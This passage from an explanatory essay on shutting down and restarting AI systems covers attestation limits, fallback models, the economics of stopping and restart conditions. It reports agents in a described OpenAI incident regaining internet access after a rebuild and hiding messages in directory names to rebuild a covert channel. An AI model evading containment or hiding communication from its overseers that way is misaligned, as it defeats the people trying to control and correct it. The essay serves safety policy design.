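In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, much as it signs its reply in a location check. This could be strong evidence that a particular GPU has loaded only approved software, but it doesn't prove that the approved software is free of flaws. A chip that fails to answer might be switched off, broken or running the forbidden model, and attestation can't distinguish between these cases.

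With a complete register of chips, the verifier could at least identify those that had not responded. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures on chip location and computing use among those that would help in an emergency shutdown. Even with a register, no method can prove that nobody has copied the weights to a computer unknown to the verifier. An honest report would therefore list the sites and machines it covers and describe the result as indeterminate if important ones were missing.

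### What happens to everyone else

A successful stop creates a second emergency for the people who rely on the system. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warned that a kill switch could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need to plan for it.

If a bank uses a hosted model to check a million card payments a day for fraud and the model stops for six hours, about 250,000 payments arrive unchecked. Approving them all would cost about $50,000 if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the average fraud is $200. Declining them all would turn away almost 250,000 legitimate payments, so the bank should clearly approve them. A hospital that uses a model to check drug doses has no such easy choice, and needs enough pharmacists on call to do the checks.

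Switching to another provider helps only if that provider has spare capacity. If three providers of equal size each run at 80% of capacity and one stops, the other two would need to run at 120%. A second product from the same provider may fail along with the first. BTW Media noted that the elevated errors OpenAI reported in July 2026 affected 18 listed components across several product families.

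Other systems can also come to depend on an AI system so heavily that nobody can safely shut it down. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats this as a fault in its own right, and the operator must restore the ability to shut the system down safely before it may continue any work that affects safety. The requirement is strict, but it makes the operator do this work before an emergency, when there is still time to build an alternative.

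#### Safe fallback

Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to prepare a replacement for each important use of a model, much as hospitals must have backup power. The replacement would usually be an older or weaker model that people have more reason to trust, and sometimes a system without AI.

If a provider learned that copies of its newest model were colluding to launch a cyberattack, for example, it would move customers who use that model for cyberdefence to the previous model. It would adjust their prompts to suit the older model and watch more closely for misuse, while the customers called in human experts. Everyone involved would have agreed on these steps and tested them beforehand. Once the provider had found and fixed the fault, it would bring the newer model back.

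The idea is sound, and parts of it already exist, since OpenAI replaced its faulty GPT-4o update with the previous version. It has three main difficulties:

- **The older model may have the same fault.** It may share training data or methods with the new one. In July, OpenAI had to stop its main model's derivatives as well, so a close relative would have been a poor fallback.
- **A weaker model makes more mistakes.** If the error rate rose from 2% to 5% on 100,000 cases a day, somebody would have to catch 3,000 more errors.
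- **The replacement has to be ready.** Keeping a copy that can start within seconds means paying all year for the memory it occupies. A fallback that nobody has tried can also develop hidden failures, just as a stop can.

A fallback is most valuable for the few uses where an interruption could injure people, and less valuable for uses that can wait, such as planning a holiday with a chatbot.

#### Will a costly stop come too late?

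If a stop is very expensive, the people in charge may put it off until the damage is done. A stop is worthwhile only if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds the cost of stopping divided by the harm it would prevent. If the harm is $1 billion and the stop costs $100 million, stopping is worthwhile only if the alarm is more than 10% likely to be real. A fallback that cut the cost to $10 million would lower this threshold to 1%.

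If that probability starts at 1% and doubles every hour as evidence comes in, the less disruptive stop can happen immediately, while the more disruptive one has to wait three hours and 19 minutes. An agent working at 20 seconds a step would take about 600 steps in that time. This delay occurs even though the decision-maker in this example is acting rationally.

Some evidence suggests that real decisions depend on the expected losses in this way. Perez found that 209 of 241 recorded stops of harmful AI systems (87%) were private withdrawals, agency orders, court orders or cut-offs by a provider. People who make such decisions normally weigh the losses before they act. The players in RAND's exercise also asked for more detail on the side effects of the emergency measures they wanted to take.

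The disruption a stop causes cannot be the whole explanation, though. Stopping OpenAI's evaluation on June 27 would not have inconvenienced any customers, so a fallback would not have changed the staff's decision. A decision-maker who isn't affected by the disruption may also act too readily, as Commerce's critics would say the department did in June.

The objection is strongest for very broad stops. If ministers closed a whole data centre, as the rejected British amendment would have allowed, a fallback model in the same building would shut down too. For narrower stops, providers can answer most of the objection by preparing fallbacks and freezing suspect groups early. Making stops less disruptive would lead to more false ones, but each would do less harm.

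### When to restart

OpenAI's first restart in July 2026 failed despite real repairs by its engineers. They preserved the compromised software service's storage on July 5 and brought a rebuilt version online early on July 6. The rebuild incidentally erased the agents' message board. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed, so the repairs evidently had some effect. But less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again, and they soon created a new message board by hiding messages in directory names.

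OpenAI said it had trained these agents while the first board and the internet access existed. They had probably learned to look for such channels. Rebuilding the service removed one channel but not the cause, because the learned behaviour would have remained in the agents' weights.

A stop policy can guard against this by setting conditions for a restart. The first is that responders preserve the evidence by copying the weights, logs, disks and, where possible, memory to storage that no agent can alter. OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights, which keeps them available to investigators while preventing ordinary use. Responders should make very few copies, because each extra one could be stolen.

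Next, somebody has to diagnose the cause. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* sets a rule for restarting a system that has caused losses by acting faster than its overseers could respond. The operator must first audit everything the system did while oversight was inadequate, repair the harm and change the architecture so that the same gap cannot recur. A similar audit after July 5 would have required OpenAI to work out what the agents had been telling one another, which it could hardly have done in time to restart two days later. If investigators can't find the cause, the operator could still restart the system without the tools or network access that made the harm possible.

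A named person who is not responsible for meeting a launch date should then approve the restart in writing, stating the cause and the repair. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that AI companies' proposals for a much larger stop, pausing frontier development, do not define what would lift the pause or who would decide.

The system should also return in stages. OpenAI's second restart was much more careful than its first. After the breach, it paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a limited, more secure way to run code and reviewed each type of work separately. A significant number of Astra training and evaluation workloads were still paused on August 18, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new environments. It acknowledged great cost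 and delays, and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Before the launch, OpenAI said it would also release Astra in stages, at first offering advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers.

Each stage has to be long enough to reveal the fault. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 host-days, running 100 hosts for one day has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, while running 1,000 hosts for three days has a 95% chance. These figures apply to accidental faults. A hostile agent could behave well until the full return, so the operator should keep the new limits and monitoring in place afterwards.
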